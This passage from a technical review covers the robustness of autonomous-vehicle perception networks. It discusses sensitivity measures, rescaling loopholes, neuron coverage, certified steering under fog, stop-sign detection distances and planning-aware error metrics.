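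If scores vary in proportion to how often heavy noise occurs, the low-noise network has the better average unless the messages are badly degraded more than half the time. But the average is a poor basis for choosing a network, because the low-noise network loses more than half its score in the conditions where a driver would have the least warning. More training noise doesn't always help either. In a second set-up with one front camera, one front radar and the messages, the network trained with medium noise scored 0.57 under heavy noise, while the one trained with high noise scored 0.52.

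The network also received an estimate of each message's accuracy, which it could use to weight the message. None of the experiments separates the effect of this estimate from that of the training noise. A camera could provide a similar estimate from its exposure settings and the EMVA noise formula, but a network without one has to infer the noise level from the image.

Networks need to be trained for missing data, just as they do for noisy data. When a network was trained with messages from every eligible road user, its score fell from 0.69 to 0.34 when only a quarter of those users sent messages. Another network, trained with a quarter of the messages removed at random, scored 0.44 in the same test.

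Training against attacks can also protect against random noise. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the strongest Gaussian noise reduced an ordinary network's accuracy from 91.1% to 39.9%, but reduced the adversarially trained network's accuracy only from 85.1% to 79.5%. The comparison did not include a network with the unit-level penalty or one trained on the noise itself. A developer considering the penalty as protection against sensor noise should therefore first train a network on realistic noise, then add the penalty and check, over several random seeds, whether the network detects more pedestrians in noisy images at the same accuracy on clean ones.

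## What internal robustness measures can prove

A developer who has trained a detector with a sensitivity penalty can show an assessor that its units barely react to noise. That alone doesn't establish that the detector's output is stable, which is what the assessor wants to know. A network can score well because of how its weights are scaled, or because the score doesn't account for how small changes add up.

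### Rescaling and accumulation

Rescaling a ReLU network's weights and constants can shrink the measured change in an activation without changing the function the network computes, so the network still misses the same pedestrians. In the first section's example, noise raised a unit's activation from 0.3 to 0.5. Suppose the unit's outgoing weight is 1. If we multiply its incoming weights and constant by 0.1 and its outgoing weight by 10, the activation becomes 0.03 without noise and 0.05 with it, so the measured change falls from 0.2 to 0.02. The next layer still receives 10 × 0.03 = 0.3 without noise and 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 with it.

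Because ReLU(az) = a·ReLU(z) for any positive a, a network's output stays the same if one layer's weights and biases are multiplied by a and the next layer's weights are divided by a. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017) uses this property to construct infinitely many sets of weights that make a network behave identically but give very different values for its "flatness", a measure of how little the training error rises when the weights change. According to *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021), the weights of a layer before batch normalisation can be scaled without adjusting the next layer, because the normalisation brings each channel's values to a standard spread and so cancels the change.

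Training can lead to this loophole without anyone intending it. *Autoencoders*, a chapter of the textbook *Deep Learning* by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, gives an example using networks that compress an input with an encoder and reconstruct it with a decoder. If a sensitivity penalty covers only the encoder, the encoder can multiply its input by a tiny number and the decoder can divide by the same number. The penalty then approaches zero and the reconstruction stays perfect, but the network has learned nothing about the data. The usual safeguard is to make the encoder and decoder share weights.

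Small changes in many units can also add up to a large change in the output. Suppose 1,000 units feed an output that estimates a distance in metres, each with an outgoing weight of 1. Each activation is normally 1, and the output adds a constant of −950, so the estimate is 50 metres. If a disturbance raises every activation by 0.01, each unit changes by only 1%, but the estimate rises to 60 metres. If the changes were the same size but independent and random in direction, they would mostly cancel, leaving a typical error of about 0.3 metres. Fog and changes in exposure alter many pixels in the same direction, so a developer can't assume that the resulting changes in the units will cancel.

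### Repairing the inference

The previous section's remedy for rescaling was to divide each change by the activation's typical size. Zhang and colleagues' original sensitivity formula has no such correction, but they use a normalised version to compare layers. The normalised ratio can be unstable. After the ReLU in the twelfth convolutional layer of their ordinary network, it jumped from 5.4 under attacks of one grey level to 20.6 under attacks of two, then stayed between about 17 and 21 as the attacks grew to eight. Before the ReLU, it rose steadily from 0.83 to 1.54. The jump is probably because the ReLU sets many activations to zero, so the divisor is close to zero for some images. Dividing by a unit's average activation over many images would give a steadier ratio.

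Normalisation does nothing about accumulation, since every unit in the distance example changes by just 1%. For that, the developer has to weight each unit's sensitivity by its effect on the output. If the units feed the output directly with weights v_i, then

average change in output ≤ Σ |v_i| s_i,

where s_i is the sensitivity of unit i. In the distance example the sum is 1,000 × 1 × 0.01 = 10 metres, which is the true change. Rescaling leaves the sum alone, because 10 × 0.02 equals 1 × 0.2. The sum is too pessimistic when changes cancel, and it covers only the images and perturbations that the developer sampled. For units deeper in the network, v_i has to be replaced by the rate at which the output changes with the activation. That rate varies from image to image, so the inequality becomes an approximation.

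A bound on the whole network doesn't depend on samples. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2019) describes a simple one. It takes the largest sum of absolute incoming weights for any unit in each fully connected layer, then multiplies these sums across the layers. The product is a Lipschitz constant, meaning that the output can change by at most this multiple of the largest change in any input value. In the distance example, the output layer's sum is 1,000, so activation changes of at most 0.01 can move the estimate by at most 10 metres. Rescaling a single unit can make the bound larger and less useful, but not false. In an ordinary deep network the product is usually too large to guarantee anything of interest, so designers limit it from the start.

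*What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data-Generating Distribution* (Alain and Bengio, 2014) applies the same idea by moving the penalty from the encoder to the whole function from input to reconstruction. Scaling down the encoder and scaling up the decoder to compensate then no longer reduces the penalty. For a detector, the equivalent is to penalise changes in the boxes and confidence scores, with or without a penalty on inner units.

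### The smallest change that flips a decision

Suri and Evans (2020), in *One Neuron to Fool Them All*, approach sensitivity from the other end. Instead of disturbing the image and measuring how far a unit moves, they ask how far the unit would have to move to change the network's answer. A large value therefore means that the network is insensitive to that unit. For a unit just before the final class scores, the value is

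Δ = (score of the correct class − score of the rival) / (w_rival − w_correct),

where w_rival and w_correct are the unit's weights towards the two scores. If the correct class leads by 3 and the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, raising the activation by 3 / 0.6 = 5 closes the gap.

The measure accounts for the effect on the output, but it still depends on scale. Shrinking the activation tenfold and enlarging the outgoing weights to match reduces Δ from 5 to 0.5, so the network appears ten times more sensitive even though its output is unchanged. The measure also considers only one unit at a time. If the vehicle in the distance example can tolerate an error of at most 5 metres, a single unit would have to move by 5 to reach that limit, which is 500 times as far as it does move. Yet the units together produce an error of twice the limit.

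To test whether the measure is related to robustness, Suri and Evans built an attack that alters an image until one chosen unit reaches its flipping value. They also attacked 16 units separately and counted a success if any attempt worked. The table gives results on CIFAR-10 for changes of up to eight grey levels. The standard attack targets the whole network.

| Network | Accuracy on clean images | Standard attack succeeds | One-unit attack succeeds | 16-unit attack succeeds |
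|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.0% | 99.9% | 34.1% | 99.9% |
| Trained on attacks of this type | 78.3% | 50.7% | 15.7% | 47.9% |
| Trained with a sensitivity penalty | 92.9% | 49.5% | 27.4% | 66.9% |

In the networks trained on attacks, success fell as Δ rose for about the first 400 of 512 units, which supports the measure. The pattern broke down for the remaining units, which hardly vary between images.

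The standard attack overstates how robust the penalty makes the network. Under that attack, the penalised network is as robust as an adversarially trained one and nearly 15 points more accurate on clean images. But an attack on 16 separate units, shown in the last column, succeeded on two-thirds of the images, even though it uses less information than an attack on the whole network. The standard attack must therefore have missed many harmful changes. Suri and Evans also found that adversarial images made for an ordinary network often fooled the penalised one, which they call peculiar. Both results suggest that the penalty partly made weaknesses harder to find instead of removing them.

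The first version of the penalty used Δ directly and produced "degenerate solutions", with enormous class scores or extremely small weights. The version in the table penalizes heavy reliance on any single unit. Deleting the most sensitive 20% of units did not help, as it lowered accuracy by nine percentage points and robustness by three. Deleting almost half the units, chosen from the least sensitive, made nearly no difference.

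### How well the measures predict robustness

The most favourable large study, by Novak and colleagues, examined whole networks rather than individual units. It linked small Jacobians to accuracy on new images, and also found that the Jacobian's size at a single test image helps predict whether the network will classify that image correctly. The networks were all fully connected, and the study measured accuracy on ordinary images, so the finding doesn't carry over directly to a convolutional detector in fog.

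The link to the output is weaker for single units. Zhang and colleagues ranked the units in a late layer twice, once by sensitivity and once by how much they contributed to the wrong answer under attack. The rank correlation averaged 0.43 over the ten classes of CIFAR-10, so one ranking accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in the other. Attacks aimed at different wrong classes also disturbed much the same units in early layers but different ones in late layers. A developer who measures late-layer sensitivity under one perturbation may therefore learn little about sensitivity under another.

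*How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes whether penalising a quantity improves a network from whether a lower value of that quantity reliably indicates a better one. Weight decay often improves a network, but the size of the weights can be an unreliable indicator of quality because rescaling changes it. The best form of the Jacobian may also depend on whether it is used as a penalty or an indicator. The 2017 study of gradient penalties in the previous section got somewhat better results by penalising the gradients of raw class scores, whereas Novak and colleagues found that the Jacobian of the probabilities predicted accuracy better.

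Cheng and colleagues compared 16 pairs of measures on many trained networks. Measures based on the networks' outputs performed better than those based on their weights, and measures that used larger disturbances often explained the results much better than those that used infinitely small ones. This is only indirect evidence about sensor noise, because the researchers disturbed the weights rather than the images and studied ordinary test error. The finding about larger disturbances is consistent with the previous section's example of a ReLU unit that reacted only to a disturbance of realistic size.

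None of these experiments tested whether low unit-level sensitivity to one disturbance, such as camera noise, predicts a detector's performance under another, such as rain. A developer who claims that it does would have to supply the data, ideally from several networks and with perturbations not used in training.

### The dispute over neuron coverage

Neuron coverage measures a set of tests rather than a network. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced it as a replacement for code coverage. A unit counts as covered if at least one test image raises its activation above a threshold, and the score is the share of units covered. In *DeepXplore*, all 10,000 test images of handwritten digits together covered between 57.7% and 83.6% of the units in three networks, which left room for a higher score. The hope was that tests with higher coverage would find more faults.

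Later experiments mostly contradicted this. Dong and colleagues trained 25 networks, retrained each on three kinds of attacked images, and compared coverage with robustness across all 100 networks. They found only a limited correlation, and raising coverage did not improve robustness. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues generated 2,095 test sets for eight networks, including two that steer a car, and deliberately increased coverage in many of the sets. Higher coverage correlated strongly with finding more faults in only 2 of 64 comparisons, and the correlation was negative in 33. Higher coverage also tended to make the images less natural, with a negative correlation in 44 comparisons. This is a serious drawback for vehicles, because images that no camera would produce are poor evidence of how a network will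 perform on the road.

*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) offers an explanation for the early successes. Methods that raised coverage also searched for adversarial images, and that search, rather than the higher coverage, probably found the faults. Still, coverage-driven methods may find faults of a different kind. In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), Yang, Shi and colleagues found that retraining on ordinary gradient-based attacks did not repair the faults that coverage-driven methods had uncovered. In *NPC* (2022), coverage rose as a test set included more natural errors, but did not always rise as it included more adversarial ones. Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against making coverage the goal of test generation, though they don't call the measure useless.

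Refined versions have new problems. Neural Coverage, from 2023, uses the spread of activations and the correlations between them instead of a threshold. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, point out that adding tests can lower the score. If two tests give one unit activations of 10 and −10, the variance is 100, and adding tests with activations of 5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5. The inventors' solution is to ignore any test that would lower the score, but the result then depends on the order of the tests, and varied by up to 10.42% in Kim and colleagues' experiments. The score also has no maximum, so a developer can't use it to decide when to stop testing.

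Neuron coverage still appears in recent work. Gupta and Passerone (2025), in *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness*, list it and neuron sensitivity among their robustness metrics, and *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026) evaluates it for language models. In a vehicle's assurance argument, it is reasonable to look for missing test situations when coverage is low, but high coverage shouldn't count as evidence of robustness. The share of road and weather situations tested is easier to relate to risk.

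### Ranking units by criticality

Engineers of conventional car software ask which modules could cause a fatal outcome by failing alone. They trace signals back from the actuator to the sensor and class each module as critical or not. In *Neural Criticality*, Diviš and Hrúz (2021) adapt this analysis to neural networks. For every image and every filter, they set the weights of the filter, which produces one channel, to zero and run the network again. The filter's criticality is the loss of confidence if the answer stays correct, and a higher value, up to 2, if the answer changes.

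In an analysis of four image classifiers using 150 images each of street signs and mountain bikes, removing a single filter could change the answer from MobileNetV2 and EfficientNetB0, which are designed to need little computation. The most critical filters were concentrated in early layers that compress information into a few channels. VGG16 and ResNet50V2 spread the work more widely and were barely affected when one filter failed. A carmaker that chooses a compact network to save computing power might therefore also be accepting more single points of failure.

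Rescaling can't distort this ranking, because a channel set to zero contributes nothing whatever its outgoing weights are. But the test simulates a failed component, such as corrupted memory, and failures of that kind fall under ISO 26262. A grainy image instead disturbs all the channels at once without disabling any. The remedies Diviš and Hrúz suggest, such as storing critical weights twice and comparing the copies, address component failures. They had also suspected that critical filters made attacks possible, but removing those filters generally didn't improve accuracy on attacked images.

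In *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing*, Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues (2020) also use a ranking, but to judge test sets. They identify the units that matter most to the network's decisions and measure how varied those units' activations are across a test set. This avoids giving credit for activating units that have no influence, but the result still describes the tests rather than the network.

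### Uses in development and assurance

Internal measures are most useful for finding where a problem arises. A noise test may show that a detector misses more pedestrians at dusk, but not why. The peak that Zhang and colleagues observed at the third layer under Gaussian noise gives a developer somewhere to look, and a criticality ranking shows where redundancy would help most. The developer then needs another noise test to check whether a repair works.

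Internal robustness measures can also flag a regression when a new version of a network has the same accuracy as the old one. The developer runs both versions on the same images with the same perturbations and compares normalised or output-weighted scores. Networks that differ only in their random seed can differ considerably in robustness, so the developer first needs to know the usual spread between seeds. Calculating the Jacobian doesn't require labels, so a carmaker could check every release on thousands of hours of foggy recordings in which nobody has marked the pedestrians, then pay for labels only where the score has risen.

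Some internal quantities make other evidence easier to obtain. Fewer undecided ReLU units mean faster proofs, and the assessor can rely on the finished proof without trusting the unit count. Records of sensitivity checks can also support a claim under ISO/PAS 8800 that the developer looked for fragile layers, set limits in advance and acted when a release exceeded them. This claim is about the development process, so the assessor still needs separate evidence of how often the detector fails.

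### When the measure becomes the target

A low sensitivity score is weaker evidence of robustness when the network was trained to have one. Suppose half of a developer's candidate networks are robust, and that without a training penalty on sensitivity, 80% of the robust networks and 20% of the fragile ones have low scores. A low score then raises the probability that a network is robust from 50% to 80%. If the penalty increases those shares to 95% and 90%, a low score raises the probability only to 51%. The penalty may also have made more of the networks robust, but the score can't establish that, because nearly every network now has a low one.

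The assessor should therefore ask which measures and perturbations the developer used in training and give most weight to results on different ones. For a network trained to resist Gaussian noise in its inner units, the assessor could count the pedestrians it misses in night recordings from a different camera. The assessor should also vary the attacks, as the gap between 49.5% and 66.9% in Suri and Evans's results shows. A valid certificate, by contrast, still holds for every input it covers even if the developer trained the network specifically to pass the verifier.

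## How perception errors become driving errors

A certificate limits how much a network's output can change, but that output goes through several more stages before it affects the car's motion. Software discards weak detections, links the rest over time, merges them with data from other sensors and plans a path. Each stage can absorb an error or enlarge it. *How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) explains that an error affects the plan only if it alters something the planner uses, such as an obstacle's position or the shape of the lane, and affects the car's motion only if neither the controller nor a safety override cancels it.

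### Thresholds and tracking

A vehicle usually keeps only the boxes whose confidence exceeds a fixed threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, noise that lowers the confidence for a pedestrian from 0.95 to 0.60 has no effect, but noise that lowers it from 0.51 to 0.49 removes the pedestrian. A certificate that confidence will move by no more than 0.05 therefore guarantees that the vehicle will keep a pedestrian at 0.60, but not one at 0.51.

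The tracker hides short gaps in detection by keeping an object for a while after the detector loses it. But it can magnify position errors, because it estimates speed from successive positions. Suppose a camera records ten frames a second and the detector places an oncoming car half a metre too far away in one frame. Subtracting one position from the next turns this into a speed error of 5 metres per second, or 18 km/h. Averaging over more frames reduces the error but makes the tracker slower to detect when the other car brakes. Salay and colleagues describe how such errors could cause a crash when a car waiting to turn left at a junction miscalculates the speed of an oncoming vehicle and pulls out in front of it.

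The length of gaps in detection matters more than the overall detection rate. In *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), a simulated car followed another vehicle while its perception had random gaps. Collisions became rarer as the detection rate rose to about 75%, but further increases made no difference. The duration of the gaps had a much larger effect. A test report that gives only the share of frames with a correct detection therefore leaves out gap duration, which is the more useful figure.

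### Misses with a common cause

A tracker handles scattered misses much better than misses that share a cause. If a detector misses a pedestrian in 10% of frames, the probability that it misses the pedestrian in all five of five given frames is 0.1⁵, or 0.00001, when the misses are independent, but close to 0.1 when fog causes them all.

Real detectors fall somewhere in between. Suppose 10% of encounters take place in fog, and the miss rate is 55% in fog and 5% elsewhere, which again averages 10%. Even if misses are independent within each kind of weather, the probability of five in a row is

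0.1 × 0.55⁵ + 0.9 × 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.005,

about 500 times the figure for fully independent misses. Nearly all of it comes from the fog.

Salay and colleagues split each driving scenario by conditions that affect perception, such as rain, lighting and the colour of other vehicles, and estimate the rate of dangerous sequences in each. Weather records and vehicle sales figures can show how common these conditions are. Some of the conditions also affect the car's motion. Heavy rain, for example, obscures the view and makes the road slippery, so late detections tend to coincide with long braking distances.

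Errors in distance can persist in the same way. A car travelling at 20 metres per second with ten distance estimates a second receives about ten estimates over a 20-metre braking window, but these may not be independent chances to correct a mistake. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) treats independence as the best case, because overestimates at neighbouring moments are likely to be positively correlated. If a car fails its safety target even under this assumption, the developer can reject the system without knowing the true correlation, although meeting the target would prove little.

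### Combining sensors

If a camera and a lidar each miss 10% of pedestrians independently, both will miss 1% of them. If the same fog causes the misses in both, they could both miss as many as 10%. A car that reacts when either sensor reports an object will miss fewer pedestrians than a car that reacts only when both do, but it will also brake more often for objects that aren't there.

Possenti and colleagues point out that some faults make sensor fusion fail even though each sensor seems to work properly. If a bump turns a camera by one degree, an object 50 metres away appears about 0.9 metres to one side, which could make a pedestrian in the road appear to be on the pavement. Giving more weight to the more reliable sensor doesn't help, because neither one looks unreliable. Delays also cause mismatches. If lidar data arrives a tenth of a second late while the car approaches an obstacle at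 20 metres per second, the two sensors' distance readings differ by two metres.

Weighting by reliability works better when the degradation is visible in the data. *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation* (2026) uses this approach for a simulated car with a camera and a lidar, and the car completed a test route in low light at night. The paper also reports three weaknesses: the reliability estimates for the two sensors have different scales, a shift in the camera's colours may barely register, and the estimates become uninformative when a sensor fails completely. For complete failure, it suggests a separate health signal or a fallback manoeuvre.

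In *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025) tested whether fusing camera and lidar data protects Baidu Apollo, an industrial driving system, from sensor faults. They simulated faults such as a cracked lens, raindrops and a displaced lidar, and used a search algorithm to find the most harmful settings. They ran each scenario with and without the fault, because the car might have crashed anyway. The search found faults that made Apollo drive unsafely despite the fusion.

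### Planning and feedback

A car can fail to brake when its perception system misses an object, or brake unnecessarily when the system detects one that isn't there. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) classifies distance and speed errors similarly, by whether they make a dangerous situation look safe or a safe one look dangerous. Overestimating the distance to a stopped car has much the same effect as missing it. The condition |f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ τ from the first section limits overestimates and underestimates equally, so a developer may want a tighter limit on overestimates.

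The car's motion changes the next image. If a disturbance makes the car drift to the right, the lane markings shift to the left in the image, and a good steering network steers back. If the disturbance adds a constant error of 0.84 degrees and the network corrects by 3 degrees for every metre the car is off centre, the car settles 0.28 metres from the centre of the lane instead of drifting further. Feedback can also make things worse, because the camera on a car near the edge of its lane captures images unlike those in the training data, and the network may steer badly in response. Recorded images can't show either effect, because they stay the same however the network steers.

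### From pixels to a lane departure

In *Testing Between the Test Cases*, Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) tried to predict from a network's weights whether a car would stay in its lane. They used the CARLA simulator to drive on a highway loop and an arterial road with tighter corners. For each road, they trained one network only on clear conditions and another on clear conditions, fog, night and low sun. The networks controlled only the steering, while a conventional controller held the speed at 8.94 metres per second (20 mph). They tested all four networks in each of the four conditions, making 16 cases, and ran three laps per case.

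To describe a disturbance, the researchers rendered the same view from the same camera position twice, once clear and once degraded. They then blended the two images:

x(s) = x_clear + s · (x_degraded − x_clear), with s between 0 and 1.

A pixel with a brightness of 0.2 in clear air and 0.6 in fog has a brightness of 0.4 at fog strength s = 0.5. The verifier has to handle only one unknown per image, s.

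The next step was to work out how much steering error the car can tolerate. The lane is 3.500 metres wide and the car 2.164 metres, including mirrors, so a car in the centre has

(3.500 − 2.164) / 2 = 0.668 metres

of room on each side. If the front wheels point Δδ radians away from the correct angle, a car with speed v and wheelbase L (the distance between its axles) changes its heading by about (v/L)Δδ every second. After t seconds its heading is off by (v/L)Δδ·t, which gives it a sideways speed of (v²/L)Δδ·t. Over T seconds the sideways movement adds up to

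y = v²T²Δδ / (2L).

With y = 0.668, L = 3.005, v = 8.94 and T = 1.85, the largest tolerable error is

Δδ = 2 × 3.005 × 0.668 / (8.94² × 1.85²) ≈ 0.0147 radians,

or 0.84 degrees. The network expresses steering as a fraction of a 70-degree limit, which is 1.222 radians, so the tolerance is 0.0147 / 1.222 ≈ 0.0120.

T is how long a steering error lasts before the car corrects it or leaves its lane. Ghalan and colleagues set T to 1.85 seconds by looking at which steering errors caused cars to leave the lane on the highway, and used the same value for the arterial road.

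The verifier then checked images from positions about 14 metres apart, 133 of them on the arterial road. At each position it used bound propagation to calculate a limit on how far the disturbance could move the steering from the network's output on the clear image. To keep the bounds tight, the researchers split the range of s into 16 pieces. They averaged the deviations over the lap, counting left and right with opposite signs, because a brief error that soon reverses hardly moves the car. They had first tried the worst single frame, but this rejected networks that drove well. A network was certified if the average stayed within 0.0120 for every choice of strengths, including a different strength at each position.

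### What the verifier and the laps found

The table shows the car's largest distance from the centre of the lane and the verifier's decision. The limit is 0.668 metres.

| Condition | Highway, clear training | Highway, mixed training | Arterial, clear training | Arterial, mixed training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.28 m, certified | 0.12 m, certified | 0.42 m, certified | 0.40 m, certified |
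| Fog | 0.40 m, certified | 0.11 m, certified | Left lane, refused | 0.59 m, refused |
| Night | Left lane, refused | 0.26 m, certified | Left lane, refused | 0.30 m, refused |
| Low sun | Left lane, refused | 0.16 m, certified | Left lane, refused | 0.67 m, certified |

All eight highway decisions matched the driving results. Two had to match, because the clear condition has no disturbance, so the deviation is zero by definition. The other six are good evidence that the method can separate safe cases from unsafe ones, although the researchers had tuned T on the same road.

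On the arterial road, the network with mixed training drove safely in fog and at night but received no certificate for either. No single strength of fog or darkness pushed its average steering error beyond the tolerance, but the researchers found combinations of strengths that varied by position and produced errors of 1.18 and 1.21 times the tolerance. CARLA applies the same fog everywhere, so no lap could include these combinations. Real fog is patchy, but it would have to vary in a very specific way to push the steering in the same direction all along the road. The refusals were correct for the set of images the verifier checked, which was much larger than the set the car would plausibly encounter.

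At full strength, the network trained only on clear images had an average steering error of 0.69 of the tolerance in fog and 0.37 under low sun, so a check of the fully degraded images would have passed it. At intermediate strengths the error exceeded the tolerance, reaching 1.01 (at s = 0.41) and 1.87 (at s = 0.60). Ghalan and colleagues rightly conclude that the failure lay between the test cases, and that checking both ends of a range doesn't establish safety in the middle.

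But this doesn't explain why the car left its lane. The laps used fog and low sun only at full strength, where the average error was within the tolerance. More likely, the average hid large errors. If the car steers left by twice the tolerance for half the lap and right by the same amount for the other half, the average error is zero, although either error could take it out of its lane. Feedback may also have contributed, since a drifting car receives images from positions the verifier never examined. On the highway, too, the refusal under low sun depended on varying strengths that no lap used.

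The figure of 1.01 is also sensitive to small changes in T. The tolerance depends on the square of T, so reducing T from 1.85 to 1.84 seconds would bring the error within the limit. The low-sun figure of 1.87 would stay above the limit unless T fell to about 1.35 seconds. The highway decisions hold for values of T that differ by a factor of up to 1.7, but that doesn't show that a value of T fitted on a highway suits a road with sharper bends.

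A certificate in this study doesn't indicate how much room the car has left. With mixed training, the arterial network was certified for low sun but used almost all of its 0.668 metres of room. At night it had no certificate and strayed by no more than 0.30 metres. The verifier measures only how much the disturbance changes the steering. It doesn't account for steering errors on a clear day, when this network already strayed by 0.40 metres.

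The blend is another approximation. By the fog formula given earlier, blending an image of fog at 150 metres visibility with a clear image at s = 0.41 makes an object 20 metres away look as it would at a visibility of about 410 metres, and an object 80 metres away look as it would at about 600 metres. No single density of real fog would produce that picture. A blend of day and night is similarly unrealistic because it contains half-bright headlights in half-bright daylight.

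The networks are small, with between 5,152 and 101,888 ReLU units, and drive at a low, constant speed using a single camera. The researchers attribute the difficulties on the arterial road to the road itself, which has tighter bends than the highway. Network size and image resolution didn't explain the difficulties, and neither did bad luck in training, because the researchers trained 16 more networks on mixed conditions for that road and none passed a stricter driving test in a total of 83 laps. A result from one road may therefore not hold on another. The calculation for each case takes only a few minutes, about as long as driving it in the simulator, so a developer could use it to choose which fog strengths to test next.

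### Seeing a stop sign in time

Instead of following a steering error through to the car's position, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, asked whether detectors recognise a stop sign early enough for the car to stop. Their work for NIST, the US standards institute, uses a common formula for stopping distance in metres:

s·r / 3.6 + s² / (250·f),

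where s is the speed in km/h, r the reaction time in seconds and f the friction between tyres and road. At 30 mph with a reaction time of one second, a car needs about 26 metres on dry asphalt (f = 0.75) and 51 metres on wet asphalt (f = 0.25). The study set the limit at 25.55 metres.

Five detectors examined each image. The average of their confidence scores had to reach 0.75 before the car came within 25.55 metres of the sign, and had to stay at or above 0.75 from then on. The researchers counted any score below 0.20 as zero. If four detectors report the sign with a confidence of 0.9 and the fifth misses it, the average is 0.72 and the test fails, although a majority vote would have found the sign.

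The researchers ran 2,028 simulated scenarios with different weather, light and obstructions. Dense fog and a low sun had the worst effect among the weather settings, but a partly hidden sign could cause a failure even in good weather. With a parked ambulance covering part of the sign on a clear day, the average was close to zero at 25.55 metres and reached 0.75 only within 13.55 metres. A car at 30 mph travels 13.4 metres in one second, so with a one-second reaction time it would reach the sign just as it began to brake. Even with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, it would pass the sign at nearly 15 mph.

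Confidence can also fall as the car gets closer. At night in heavy rain, with the same ambulance in the way, average confidence rose to 0.68 at 16.55 metres, dropped to 0.55 at 13.55 metres and then recovered. If a planner had started to brake at the first reading, it might have released the brakes at the second. The rain scenarios are probably more dangerous than the study's test suggests, because the limit stayed at the dry-road distance of 25.55 metres even though a wet road could require twice that.

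Vassilev and colleagues treat disagreement among the detectors as a warning sign, which works only if at least one of them sees the object. When they altered the colour, contrast and texture of the sign, the detectors' average fell to about 0.15 at 31.55 metres and the detectors agreed more closely. A car that slows only when its detectors disagree would have continued at full speed. A few runs with a real car also produced a sudden loss of confidence and a failure by every detector to see the sign.

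The study does not show what a vehicle would do, because it only calculates whether the car could stop in time, with no planner or brakes involved. It also covers only stop signs. A self-driving car's map may show where the permanent signs are, but the car would still have to detect a temporary one at a building site. The detectors were also trained on everyday photographs, so a carmaker's own network might do better.

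### Counting errors by what they cost

Ordinary accuracy scores count all misses equally. Missing a parked car 50 metres away in the next lane lowers a detector's score as much as missing one 10 metres straight ahead. Several newer measures give more weight to errors that would change how the vehicle drives.

*Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) proposes a planning-aware version of average precision, which leaves out hidden objects and those with little influence on the car's path. It also compares the corners of each box instead of the centre. If a detector gets a lorry's centre right but underestimates its length by two metres, the centre error is zero, but the rear of the lorry is a metre closer than the detector estimates. In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), a missed car counts as hazardous only if it is inside a region of interest in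 front of the vehicle.

Another approach compares the path a planner chooses given the detected objects with the path it would choose given the true ones. This measures the effect on planning directly, but Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) note in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* that the result isn't a physical quantity an engineer can interpret. It also depends on the planner, so a detector's score could change when only the planner has changed.

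Kaul and colleagues instead calculate how hard the car would have to brake. For an object at distance R, with a closing speed of Δv and a reaction time of t, the required deceleration is

a = Δv² / (2(R − Δv·t)),

if the object keeps a constant speed. With a closing speed of 15 metres per second and a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, an object 50 metres away requires braking at about 2.5 metres per second squared. If the detector still misses it at 20 metres, the figure is 7.3, close to an emergency stop. For a missed object, the score is the highest deceleration required while the miss lasts. For a phantom, it is the average deceleration multiplied by how long the phantom persists, which gives a loss of speed. A third score measures how sharply the car would have to swerve.

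The table shows the results for cars in the nuScenes dataset. BEVFusion uses cameras and lidar, and the other two systems use only lidar.

| System | Phantom cars | Total speed loss (m/s) | Missed cars | Total peak braking (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB3DMOT | 36,239 | 60,242 | 3,252 | 7,550 |
| CenterPoint | 40,172 | 39,955 | 3,554 | 8,247 |
| BEVFusion | 3,440 | 4,723 | 3,865 | 9,766 |

AB3DMOT produces fewer phantoms than CenterPoint, but they last longer and would slow the car more. BEVFusion produces far fewer phantoms than either, but it misses more real cars and has the highest total for braking. It would suit a developer worried about rear-end collisions after needless braking, but perhaps not one worried about hitting an undetected car. The ranking could also change with the confidence threshold, which was 0.1 for all three systems even though their scores aren't directly comparable.

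Across the systems and two datasets, between 65% and 93% of errors fell below the study's limits for a critical error. That supports the idea that raw error counts exaggerate the danger, but the study's scores exaggerate it too. The software checks whether a collision is physically possible but doesn't use lane positions, so it includes cars on the other side of the road. Among the missed cars in nuScenes that seemed to require hard braking, about 90% were outside the vehicle's path. A stricter check kept 2% of the missed objects, compared with 98% under the original one. The worst phantom object had a calculated speed loss of 200 metres per second (720 km/h), which is impossible because a car would stop before losing that much speed.

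Kaul and colleagues recommend their scores for finding errors worth investigating but say the scores are unsuitable for safety certification. A developer could use them to choose a few hundred recordings out of many thousands, then replay those scenes in a simulator that includes the planner and brakes.

### Trusting simulated sensors

These studies rely heavily on simulation, and a simulated sensor can give misleading results even when its images look right. Before settling on pairs of rendered images, Ghalan and colleagues tried the standard fog formula. It matched CARLA's own fog fairly well, accounting for about 85% of the variation in the road portion of the image. But the steering network reacted far more strongly to the formula's fog than to the rendered fog. A developer who checked only how closely the images matched would have accepted the formula and overestimated the effect of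 CARLA's fog on steering.

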